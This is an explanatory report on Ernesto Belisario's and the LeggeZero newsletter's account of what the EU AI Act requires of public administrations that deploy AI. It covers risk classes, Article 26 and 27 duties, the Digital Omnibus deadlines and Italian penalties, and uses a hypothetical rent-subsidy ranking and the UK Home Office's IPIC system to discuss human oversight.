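# Ernesto Belisario on what the EU AI Act requires of public administrations that use AI

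## Who Ernesto Belisario is and what the AI Act asks of a deployer

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds both the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, including ministries, hospitals, schools and town halls. Ernesto Belisario is an Italian lawyer who explains the Act to public bodies through a weekly newsletter called LeggeZero, courses for officials and his work as a legal adviser.

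### Belisario's work

Belisario practises technology and administrative law and co-founded the law firm E-Lex. He was still listed as its co-founder in Radio Radicale's *Da SEO a GEO. Le nuove regole della visibilità nell'era dell'AI* (2026), the recording of a debate held on 5 November 2026. According to a 2023 conference biography on the events site Grenadine, he had practised for more than twenty years and written several books.

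The fullest account of his career is in a course brochure, Formazione Maggioli's *Intelligenza artificiale per le pubbliche amministrazioni* (2024). According to its biography of him, he assists companies and public administrations in and out of court, and serves some of them as data protection officer, the person who monitors an organisation's compliance with privacy law. He used to advise the minister for simplification and public administration, and from 2014 to 2016 he sat on a standing committee on innovation and the digital agenda at the Prime Minister's office. At the time of the course, he taught law and ethics of AI at the University of Pisa.

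The course was a four-hour live session on 7 June 2024. It cost €200 and was aimed mainly at the heads and staff of public bodies' digital transition offices. Belisario covered the Act's risk classes, the duties of public administrations, the penalties, and the AI bill that the Italian government had just approved.

Belisario advises and trains the administrations he writes about. He knows how their offices work, which is a reason to take him seriously on what they can manage. He also earns part of his living from their need for help, and the publisher Maggioli, which sold the course, backs the newsletter. These interests don't make his reading of the law wrong, but they are a reason to check it against the text, especially where he describes a duty as heavy or urgent.

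LeggeZero began in November 2023 and had reached issue 130 by the end of July 2026. Reletter's directory entry, *Legge Zero*, names eight authors: Belisario, Stelio Pagnotta, Giovanni Maria Riccio, Francesca Ricciulli, Alessandro Greco, Adriana Peduto, Alessia Greco and Stefano Manca. Riccio is a founding partner of E-Lex and Peduto a partner, so much of the newsletter is the work of one firm. LeggeZero's *Quanto sei trasparente?* (2026) explains that the newsletter's writers use generative AI to search for news, compare sources, translate and correct drafts, and that the people who sign an issue answer for its errors. Most issues are joint work, so the views in them belong to the newsletter unless Belisario signs or speaks them.

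The newsletter has favoured binding rules from the start. Its first issue, LeggeZero's *AI* (2023), argued that charters of ethical principles had multiplied without settling what "avoiding bias" or "transparency" mean in practice, and that legislators had to settle this instead of leaving it to companies' voluntary commitments. It also warned against rules written out of ideology or fear. A year later, LeggeZero's *Diario di bordo* (2024) described the newsletter's writers as lawyers trying to avoid both the enthusiasm of techno-optimists and the catastrophism of techno-pessimists.

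### The risk classes

LeggeZero's special issue *AI Act*, published the day the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, explains the law in ten questions and answers. It remains the newsletter's most systematic account of the Act, and much of it is still accurate.

Risk, in the Act, means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. LeggeZero counts three classes:

- Unacceptable risk covers practices that the Act prohibits, such as manipulation by subliminal techniques and social scoring (classifying people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment).
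- High risk covers systems that the Act permits under strict conditions, for example those that select job candidates. Providers must meet requirements on robustness, traceability and the quality of training data.
- Low or minimal risk covers things like spam filters and video games, for which the guide reports no mandatory duties.

The guide then treats the transparency duties of Article 50 separately. This is closer to the law than the many summaries that turn these duties into a fourth class, "limited risk", because a single system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties. The guide is less exact when it extends Article 50 to "all AI models", since the article covers particular cases, chiefly systems that talk to people, systems that generate synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes.

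For a public office, the most important question is whether a system is high-risk, which depends more on its purpose than on its technology. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs third-party assessment, as with medical devices and lifts. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, whose eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Much of the work in these areas is ordinary government business. Some Annex III systems are exempt because they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but one that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The same language model could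 therefore be minimal-risk when it sorts a town hall's incoming mail by department and high-risk when it ranks applicants for a post there.

### Provider and deployer

The Act assigns most of its duties to two roles, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for non-personal purposes. LeggeZero describes a deployer more simply as anyone who uses these systems professionally. The March 2024 guide states explicitly that the Act covers both public and private deployers.

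An office that buys a finished AI system and uses it is a deployer. It did not design the system, which carries the supplier's name. The office is responsible for how it uses the system, while the supplier has to carry out the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and run a quality management system.

An administration that buys an AI system can still count as its provider. A region that commissions a system from a software company and puts it into service under the region's own name meets the definition of a provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one already on the market, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The third is probably the easiest to do by accident. An office that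 uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applications for public housing may have taken on all the duties of a provider.

Under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not owe this help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An office planning to repurpose a tool would do well to check the supplier's terms for such a clause first. The March 2024 guide does not discuss how a deployer becomes a provider.

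### The duties in Article 26

Article 26 sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. LeggeZero lists five duties under it:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure compliant use;
- entrust human oversight to competent people;
- monitor the system and, where appropriate, tell the provider about malfunctions;
- cooperate with the supervisory authorities;
- assess the system's impact on fundamental rights in the cases that Article 27 covers.

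The newsletter introduces the list with "among other things", so it does not present the list as complete. In July 2024, when the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the newsletter published another issue about it, LeggeZero's *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato* (2024), which includes a voice message from Belisario on why the Act concerns everyone. That issue also advises anyone who will work on the Act professionally to start from the original text and not rely on summaries, which is sound advice that also applies to the newsletter's own guide.

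The first item on the guide's list, "compliant use", does not specify what the use must comply with. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, in which the provider states the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. Several other duties depend on these instructions, so an office that accepts a high-risk system without proper instructions will have trouble meeting those duties from the first day.

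The monitoring duty is also broader than it appears in the guide. If an office has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suspension could be the most disruptive of these steps for a public service, because applications keep arriving while the system is out of use.

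Five more duties do not appear in the guide's list at all. Neither the guide nor the course brochure shows what Belisario thinks of them, so what follows comes from the Act.

**Input data.** A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A municipality that uses data from a register it has not updated for years would struggle to meet this requirement. The European Union has since allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, under strict safeguards where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new provision does not require deployers to look for bias.

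**Logs.** The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the supplier hosts the software, the logs may be on the supplier's servers, so the office needs a contract that gives it access to them.

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. This would cover a ministry that introduces software to evaluate its own staff.

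**People subject to decisions.** Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must tell those people that the system is being used on them. The inclusion of systems that only help is important in government, where an official usually signs the final act.

**Registration.** Public deployers must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database.

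These gaps don't matter much to a general reader on the day of the vote, but they matter more to a public body. Registration is a duty of public deployers in particular, and they need to prepare for logs and notices in their procurement contracts and standard letters. Under its question on rights, the guide mentions that a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role, but people are unlikely to ask for one if they never learn that a system was involved.

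The guide gives the general maximum fine for breaches other than prohibited practices as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It leaves out that Article 99 lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public authorities, which is more useful for a municipality to know.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

No public body has to comply with Article 26 yet. The March 2024 guide gave May 2024 as the expected date of entry into force, with full application two years later. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, which set the general application date at 2 August 2026. Until this summer, that date also applied to Annex III systems.

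The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records that the regulation was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, the third day after publication and six days before the old deadline. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm White & Case, confirms the 27 July date.

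In the recitals, the European Union justifies the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. LeggeZero reported as early as November 2024 that about 20 of the 27 member states had not yet designated their authorities.

| Rules | Date set in 2024 | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
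| General-purpose models, national authorities, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for providers to mark the output of generative systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, including the duties in Article 26 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
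| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities (Article 111) | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

A public body that uses AI must therefore already comply with the prohibitions, the literacy duty and Article 50. According to LeggeZero, Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of general interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Many municipal press releases could fall under this last rule.

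The final row of the table concerns Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for private users, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus kept that deadline but changed the cutoff date for qualifying for the exemption. The new wording refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is ambiguous because different sections of that chapter apply from different dates. For Annex III systems, the sensible reading is 2 December 2027.

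A municipality that installs an Annex III system in March 2027 would have until August 2030 to meet Article 26, unless a significant redesign after December 2027 brings the duties forward. If it installs a newly launched product in March 2028, the duties apply from the first day of use. The answer is less clear for a product installed in March 2028 that the supplier has sold, unchanged, since 2025. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, the grace period depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market, so later units share it. The recital is mainly about providers, but Article 111 itself uses the term "operators", which includes deployers, so the municipality could probably rely on the grace period until 2030.

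## A municipality that uses AI to allocate benefits: impact assessment and registration

Public bodies that use high-risk systems have two duties under the Act that most private users do not. They must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it and register its use in an EU database. LeggeZero's March 2024 guide mentions the assessment only briefly and does not include Belisario's view on how to carry one out, so the detail has to come from the Act.

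A hypothetical rent subsidy, not taken from Belisario, shows how the two duties work. A municipality has enough money to help 400 households with their rent, and 1,100 apply. It buys a system that a company has trained on several years of housing records. The system uses income, rent, family size, work history and earlier benefits to estimate how likely each household is to face eviction within a year, and ranks the applicants by that estimate. An official checks and signs the list, and the municipality pays households in ranked order until the money runs out.

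### Why the system is high-risk

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A recital of the Act explicitly mentions housing assistance. The municipality has money for only 400 of 1,100 households, so a household's place on the list determines whether it receives the subsidy. Because Annex III covers granting a benefit as well as judging eligibility, the system is covered even if, as the supplier might argue, it only sorts people whom the municipality has already found eligible.

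The answer would be different if the software were not AI. Many municipal rankings use points that the council has fixed in advance, for example for a low income or for each child, and the software only adds them up. According to another recital, the Act's definition of AI does not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. The system in the example meets the definition because it derives its estimates from past data. A municipality should therefore first ask its supplier where the weights come from.

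The supplier's better argument is the exemption in Article 6(3), but it fails because the exemption never covers profiling. The exemption can cover systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a person has already finished, or flag departures from earlier decision patterns, and a ranking that an official later signs resembles a preparatory task. But the Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. Estimating a family's risk of eviction clearly fits that definition.

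A supplier that relies on the exemption anyway must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must still enter the system in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* (2026), the Italian text of the Digital Omnibus amendments, deletes two items from that entry, including the summary of the supplier's grounds for claiming the exemption. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but a municipality will not find it in the database and should request it from the supplier before signing a contract.

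### The assessment under Article 27

Article 27 applies to bodies governed by public law and to private entities that provide public services, such as a cooperative that runs a housing service for the town. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it if any element changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. This could save a small town a lot of work, although a provider's assessment will not describe the town's own applicants.

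The assessment has six required contents. For the rent subsidy they might look like this:

- **The processes in which the deployer will use the system.** The housing office collects applications for six weeks, runs the system once, checks the list and publishes the result. The use must match the purpose that the provider has declared, so the office could not add that it will also use the scores to choose households for fraud checks.
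- **The period and frequency of use.** The office will produce one ranking a year for the three years of the contract, with a second run if the region adds money.
- **The people and groups likely to be affected.** These include the applicants and everyone who lives with them. The Act asks for the categories affected "in the specific context", so the office should also name groups that its own records cover badly, such as recent arrivals and self-employed people with irregular incomes.
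- **The specific risks of harm to those groups.** A family that moved to the town last year has no local history of arrears, and the system may mistake missing data for safety and rank it too low. A household that has kept up with its rent by borrowing from relatives may look safe for a similar reason. The office must take into account what the provider has disclosed about the system's accuracy and limits.
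- **The human oversight measures.** The office states who reviews the list, and how, following the instructions for use.
- **The measures to take if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints.** The office decides who can halt the ranking, and keeps the old points system ready as a fallback. It also holds back part of the budget, because a successful complaint is worth little once the money has gone.

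The municipality will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. That duty already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

Both assessments describe the process and the risks to the people concerned. Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where the latter already met an obligation. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, the article lets the deployer cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. This saves only some of the work, because a typical data protection assessment would not include how often the office runs the ranking and might barely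 cover a harm such as losing a home, which results more from the decision than from the handling of data.

After completing the assessment, the municipality must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire that the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, has to draw up. The questionnaire, which may take the form of an automated tool, must also leave room for the cross-references. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval, so the municipality does not have to wait for an answer before it starts using the system.

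In the March 2024 guide's account of the risk classes, LeggeZero writes that high-risk systems require a fundamental rights impact assessment, but its list of deployers' duties limits the assessment to the cases that Article 27 covers. The second version is the precise one. A municipality that screens job applicants with AI must carry out an assessment under Article 27, but a private company that does the same normally need not, although its system is also high-risk. Even for public bodies, Article 27 does not cover Annex I products, such as an AI medical device in a public hospital, or systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that manage a water supply. The rent subsidy system requires an assessment under either version.

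### Registration and Amsterdam's register

Under Article 49(3), before a public authority starts using the system, it must register itself in the EU database, select the system and register its use. The municipality's entry includes its contact details and those of the person submitting the entry, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights assessment and, if there is one, a summary of the data protection assessment.

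If a public authority finds that a high-risk system is missing from the database, Article 26(8) bars it from using the system and requires it to inform the provider or distributor. The rule makes sense largely because the municipality would otherwise have no provider's entry to select when it registers. That entry contains the system's purpose, a description of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, so its absence suggests that the supplier may have skipped other steps. A municipality can check for the entry in a few minutes, and it would do better to check before the tender closes than after it has paid.

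The duty to register is best read as starting in December 2027, along with the duties in Articles 26 and 27. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 26 and 27 are in Section 3, but Article 49, which contains the registration duty, is in Section 5 and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. However, the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so there are not yet any systems for municipalities to register.

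The database is public, apart from a restricted section for law enforcement, migration and border control, but it contains only a summary of the assessment. The March 2024 guide lists the assessment among the practices that make high-risk systems traceable. This is true for the authorities, but residents will be able to read only the summary unless the municipality publishes more.

In February 2025, LeggeZero's *Saper scrivere un prompt (non basta)* praised a more ambitious kind of transparency, Amsterdam's register of algorithms, as a good practice because it lets residents know about and monitor the algorithms the city uses. The newsletter also reported that the British Home Office uses AI to help process immigration cases without telling migrants, which makes the decisions hard to contest.

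The two registers differ mainly in coverage and audience. Amsterdam's register is for the city's residents, who can begin their search with a city service. The EU database is organized by the provider's product, with a municipality's use added to that entry. It also covers only the systems that the Act brings into it, so it would never include a ranking based on a fixed points formula, however many families the ranking affected, while a city register of algorithms can. But Amsterdam created its register on its own initiative, whereas the EU database is compulsory and comes with a ban on using unregistered systems. An Italian municipality could combine the two approaches by registering its system in the EU database for compliance and explaining on its own site, in plain Italian, how it ranks applicants.

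After the praise, LeggeZero adds that a register is not enough and turns to the guidelines that governments were then issuing for public bodies. It finds them paradoxical because administrations want AI to simplify their work, but the compliance that AI requires could be very hard to manage, especially for small and medium-sized bodies. The newsletter concludes that the rules have to be easy to understand and apply.

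### AgID's draft form

That month the Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), the government agency for digital administration, put out a draft questionnaire for consultation that is a fair test of this concern. AgID's *Valutazione d'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) is meant for public bodies that have to assess an AI system. Its six parts cover the system's purpose and effects, fundamental rights and fairness, technical robustness, data governance, risk management and accountability. They contain 140 numbered questions, and an appendix adds more to establish the system's risk class. Some questions apply to every permitted system, even one of minimal risk, but most of the technical ones apply only to high-risk systems.

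Parts of the form would suit the rent subsidy well. The municipality would have to explain why it chose this technology over others, whom the system will affect, how it has ensured human supervision, what procedure it will follow if the system fails, and whether the people affected know how to complain.

The form's section on fundamental rights is weak. For a high-risk system, AgID makes only one of the section's eight questions compulsory: whether the system affects fundamental rights. The questions about which rights normal use or misuse could harm, and how the administration will prevent that harm, are optional, but the office must say how it stores the model and how long it keeps the output. Article 27 requires a description of the specific risks and the measures against them, so a municipality that answered only the compulsory questions would not meet it. The form also has no question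 about the period and frequency of use.

The most valuable question for the rent subsidy may be whether a standard method without AI would work equally well, although this question is optional. The council's old points system is cheaper, and staff can explain it to a rejected applicant in two minutes.

The appendix mishandles profiling. Under the Act, profiling makes a system like this one high-risk, whatever the office thinks of the risk. But AgID makes the question about profiling compulsory only for an office that has already answered that the system poses a significant risk. An earlier version of the question is optional. An office that trusted its supplier's assurances could therefore answer every compulsory question and wrongly conclude that the ranking is not high-risk.

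### Whether the assessment has a measure

A more basic objection is that Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain, but not how to judge it. The article has no scale for the severity of a harm, no method for comparing a small risk to many applicants with a grave risk to a few, and no level of risk at which the municipality must give up the system. Two towns could assess the same product in good faith, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian legal scholar, has written about these gaps in method. The Omnibus only partly helps. The European Parliament and Council added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but the list does not mention Article 27, for which deployers get the questionnaire.

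The best reply is to show a method that works. Mantelero helped the Catalan data protection authority develop a model for these assessments, which the authority published in 2025 with worked cases. The assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and the number of people exposed, and severity depends on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to undo it. The assessor then uses tables to combine the ratings into a level of risk, and repeats the assessment after adding safeguards.

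In the rent subsidy, the risk that recent arrivals rank too low would score badly on the effort needed to undo it, because the municipality will have spent the money by the time a complaint succeeds. Holding back part of the budget would improve that rating, and an outsider could see why. Such a rating answers the complaint that assessments are arbitrary better than a yes-or-no question such as AgID's "is the system reliable?" Someone still has to judge whether a wrongly refused subsidy is a grave harm or a very grave one, and the Act sets no level at which the municipality must stop.

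### Who receives the assessment, and whether a municipality can be fined

In Italy the assessment would go to the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN), the national cybersecurity agency. Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law, designates ACN and AgID as the national authorities for AI. A draft implementing decree, the *Schema di decreto legislativo*, confirms ACN as the general market surveillance authority. Banking, securities and insurance regulators supervise AI in their sectors, and the data protection authority supervises certain uses in law enforcement, migration and justice. AgID, which drafted the form, is responsible for the bodies that certify AI systems and would not receive the municipality's assessment.

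The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company makes both the model and the system. A municipality that used one would still answer to ACN, because the European Parliament and Council extended the AI Office's competence to deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same company. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, may also read the assessment, since they can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the deployer if necessary.

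National law determines whether ACN could fine the municipality, because Article 99(8) leaves that choice to each member state. The €15 million ceiling on fines covers breaches of Article 26, but Article 27 is not on the list of provisions to which it applies, although LeggeZero gives that ceiling for every breach other than prohibited practices.

The Italian government's draft decree would fill the gap with fines of up to €1 million or 0.5% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 26 and 27 and of the right to an explanation in Article 86. It defines turnover as that of the "company or body" in its latest approved accounts, which is awkward to apply to a municipality. If revenue counted as turnover, the maximum fine would be €1 million for any municipality with revenue below €200 million. For breaches of Article 26, the decree's ceiling is far below the Act's own,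 and it is not obvious that a member state may set it so low.

The draft's articles on penalties contain no exemption or separate rule for public bodies. The explanatory report in the Italian Senate's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) expressly includes public authorities among the deployers to which the decree applies. On a plain reading, ACN could therefore fine a municipality. The legal basis would be weak, however, because Article 99(8) requires rules on fining public bodies and the draft's penalty articles contain none.

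The authorities would probably not start with a fine for a minor breach. The Italian government would let them order an offender to correct the breach, or publish a statement naming the offender if the breach has already ended. An offender that ignored an order would face a fine up to a third higher, within the same maximum. The authorities would also have to consider whether the breached duty was substantive or formal, so they should treat a municipality that filed a sound assessment late more leniently than one that never wrote any. ACN could open a case after a complaint, including one from a rejected applicant.

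These provisions come from a draft decree. The Council of Ministers gave it preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, and the government sent it to the Senate on 3 July without the opinions of ACN, AgID, the data protection authority or the joint conference of the state, regions and local authorities. Municipalities are represented in that conference and have an interest in the rule on fines, so a municipality should check the final decree before it relies on the amounts of the fines or on the lack of any mention of public bodies.

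## An official who approves an AI recommendation: human oversight

In the rent subsidy example, an official checks the system's list and signs it. Articles 14 and 26(2) of the Act, on human oversight, set out what that check requires. LeggeZero's February 2025 report on the Home Office, the British interior ministry, shows how such a check may be too weak. Activists feared that the ministry's decisions on migrants, including removals, were becoming automatic in practice, because officials had to give detailed reasons for rejecting a recommendation and so found it easier to accept one.

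### The Home Office system

The system is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), and the concern comes from Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year obtaining documents about it. Its *Automating the hostile environment* describes two features that favour accepting the system's recommendations. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. LeggeZero mentions only the first feature and slightly overstates it by saying the explanation must be detailed, which Privacy International does not say.

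The Home Office explained its position to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, in a dispute over how much it had to disclose. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude cases based on set conditions, and recommends the next action for staff to consider. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

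The Home Office argued that this is not automated decision-making. It encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting one does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office described IPIC as a way of choosing which case to work on next, and denied that it recommends whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International disagrees, because the training materials refer to recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and the residence scheme for EU citizens.

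The ICO accepted the Home Office's account after reading the withheld material in full. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it did not test how carefully officials review recommendations. The Home Office's defence and the complaint could also both be true, because a ministry can encourage officials in its manual to reject recommendations and still use software that makes rejecting them slower than accepting them.

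In August 2025 the campaigners complained formally to the ICO about IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps decide whether migrants on bail must keep wearing GPS tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint. In October 2026 *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) listed IPIC among the tools that the British immigration system was trialling or using.

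### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

Article 14 binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
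- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. On a sensible reading, a competent overseer of the rent ranking would know housing policy as well as the software, and would have been trained on this particular system and its known errors. Authority would mean being able to change the list without a superior's permission. Support would include time, access to the applicants' files and a technical contact.

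For Annex III systems, both articles apply from December 2027, but the GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A town hall risks the same finding if an official signs whatever ranking its software produces.

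### The Home Office arrangement against the Act

The Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, and it might not cover IPIC even in Italy, because the Home Office says IPIC is not trained but runs on rules, like a fixed points system. The comparison is still useful because a trained system could have the same accept and reject buttons. If the Act did apply, the Home Office would probably have the duties of both provider and deployer, since it developed the rules internally.

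There is little public evidence about caseworkers' competence and training. The Home Office released its user guides and training materials with redactions, and Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) calls the guidance to caseworkers unclear and inconsistent. The group also refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office had listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Even a well-trained caseworker will not catch these errors if they look only at the recommendation.

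The Home Office does best on authority, because any caseworker may reject a recommendation, and probably worst on support. It has no targets for acceptances and rejections, but it may still have targets for the number of cases completed, and Privacy International mentions both targets and backlogs. If a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, staff with a backlog have five minutes less for other cases each time they disagree with a recommendation.

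The Act requires the provider only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a warning in the manual might satisfy that. The IPIC screen also gives officials a reason not to disagree with the recommendation, and being aware of the bias doesn't remove that reason.

IPIC allows staff to override it, and having to enter the action separately in the main system gives them a chance to reconsider, although they could also come to treat it as routine data entry. A manual route exists if the system has to be stopped, since the Home Office told the ICO that staff weigh the same factors when they process a case manually. The tagging tool looks worse on this test. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject its recommendation, while an automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person remains tagged. The tool was used in more than 1,700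 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly.

IPIC would probably pass the tests of authority and override but could fail on support, because it asks officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Those reasons are worth recording, since they help the developers find bad rules. The Home Office could also require a short reason for acceptances, or have a second official recheck a sample of them. The annual check it described to the ICO samples the data and the rules, not the officials' reviews.

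In the same issue, LeggeZero summarised the British government's new AI playbook, which calls for a qualified person to review and approve AI output at critical points. IPIC already has a person who approves, so that principle would not settle the dispute.

### Belisario's evidence to the Senate

Ten months earlier, on 3 April 2024, Belisario had described automation bias to the Italian Senate's Justice Committee, which was studying the effect of AI on the justice system. The agenda lists the witness only as a lawyer expert in AI, but the transcript, Senato della Repubblica's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale nel settore della giustizia* (2024), names Belisario.

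He argued that AI should support people, not replace them. Everyone agrees with this in theory, he said, but two problems arise in practice. The first is that judges must give reasons for their decisions, while AI can be a black box whose output even its developers cannot explain. The second is that people treat AI output as inherently authoritative, as drivers do when they assume that the satnav has found the shortest route. In the courts, he warned, this could lead to conformism that ignores social and economic change.

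Belisario's most useful example compares two uses of one system. It could influence a judge if it drafted the reasons for a judgment, whereas lawyers using it to estimate a client's chances would not compromise anyone's rights and would probably reduce litigation. The risk therefore depends on when the output enters the decision. He was speaking about courts, but an official who receives a finished refusal letter to sign is in much the same position as the judge with the draft.

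Belisario proposed four remedies: risk analysis, better data, contracts that require transparent systems, and training. Transparency addresses the black box problem well but does less to reduce deference to AI recommendations, since a driver who knows how a satnav works will usually still follow it. He did not discuss workload or the design of the approval screen, which are the main issues in the Home Office case.

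### The Council of State's rulings

Italian courts had already dealt with human decision-making in a dispute over schoolteachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign and transfer teachers, and had sent some to distant provinces without explanation. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that administrations may use algorithms, provided that the people affected can learn how the algorithm works and judges can review it fully.

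In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court went further and held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision. The process must include a person who can check, validate or refute the automatic result. The court also prohibited algorithmic discrimination and required that the decision remain attributable to the body with the power to make it. It accepted that administrations may use algorithms for discretionary decisions as well as those the law fully determines. Italy's 2023 public contracts code repeats the main principles for procurement.

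### Article 14 of Law 132/2025

Article 14 of Law 132/2025 has applied to public administrations since 10 October 2025. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) allows them to use AI only to support their decision-making. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who "resta l'unica responsabile" (remains solely responsible) for the decisions and procedures. They must also let the people concerned know how the AI works, keep its use traceable, and adopt technical, organisational and training measures for responsible use.

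The law builds on the rulings by setting a general written rule, requiring traceability and making an individual responsible. It applies to every AI system that supports an administrative decision, whatever its risk class, so Italian officials need to know it two years before Article 26(2) applies.

In other ways the rulings demand more than Law 132/2025. "Support" is a looser standard than a human contribution able to refute the result, because an official who signs without reading has still formally received support. The rulings also cover more software. The law adopts the EU's definition of AI, which probably excludes an algorithm like the teachers' one, so the Council of State's principles still matter for any office that uses software based on fixed rules. The law is stricter for judges than for officials. Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting the law, assessing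 facts and evidence, and adopting measures, while Article 14 has no comparable list for officials.

Article 14 also does not specify who "the person" is. In Italian administrative procedure, one official often conducts the inquiry and a manager signs the decision. Under Law 241 of 1990, the general law on procedure, a manager who departs from that official's findings must state why. If the findings include an AI ranking, the manager, like the Home Office caseworker, has to do extra work to disagree. The general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions means that agreeing also takes some work, but the software can draft the reasons for agreeing.

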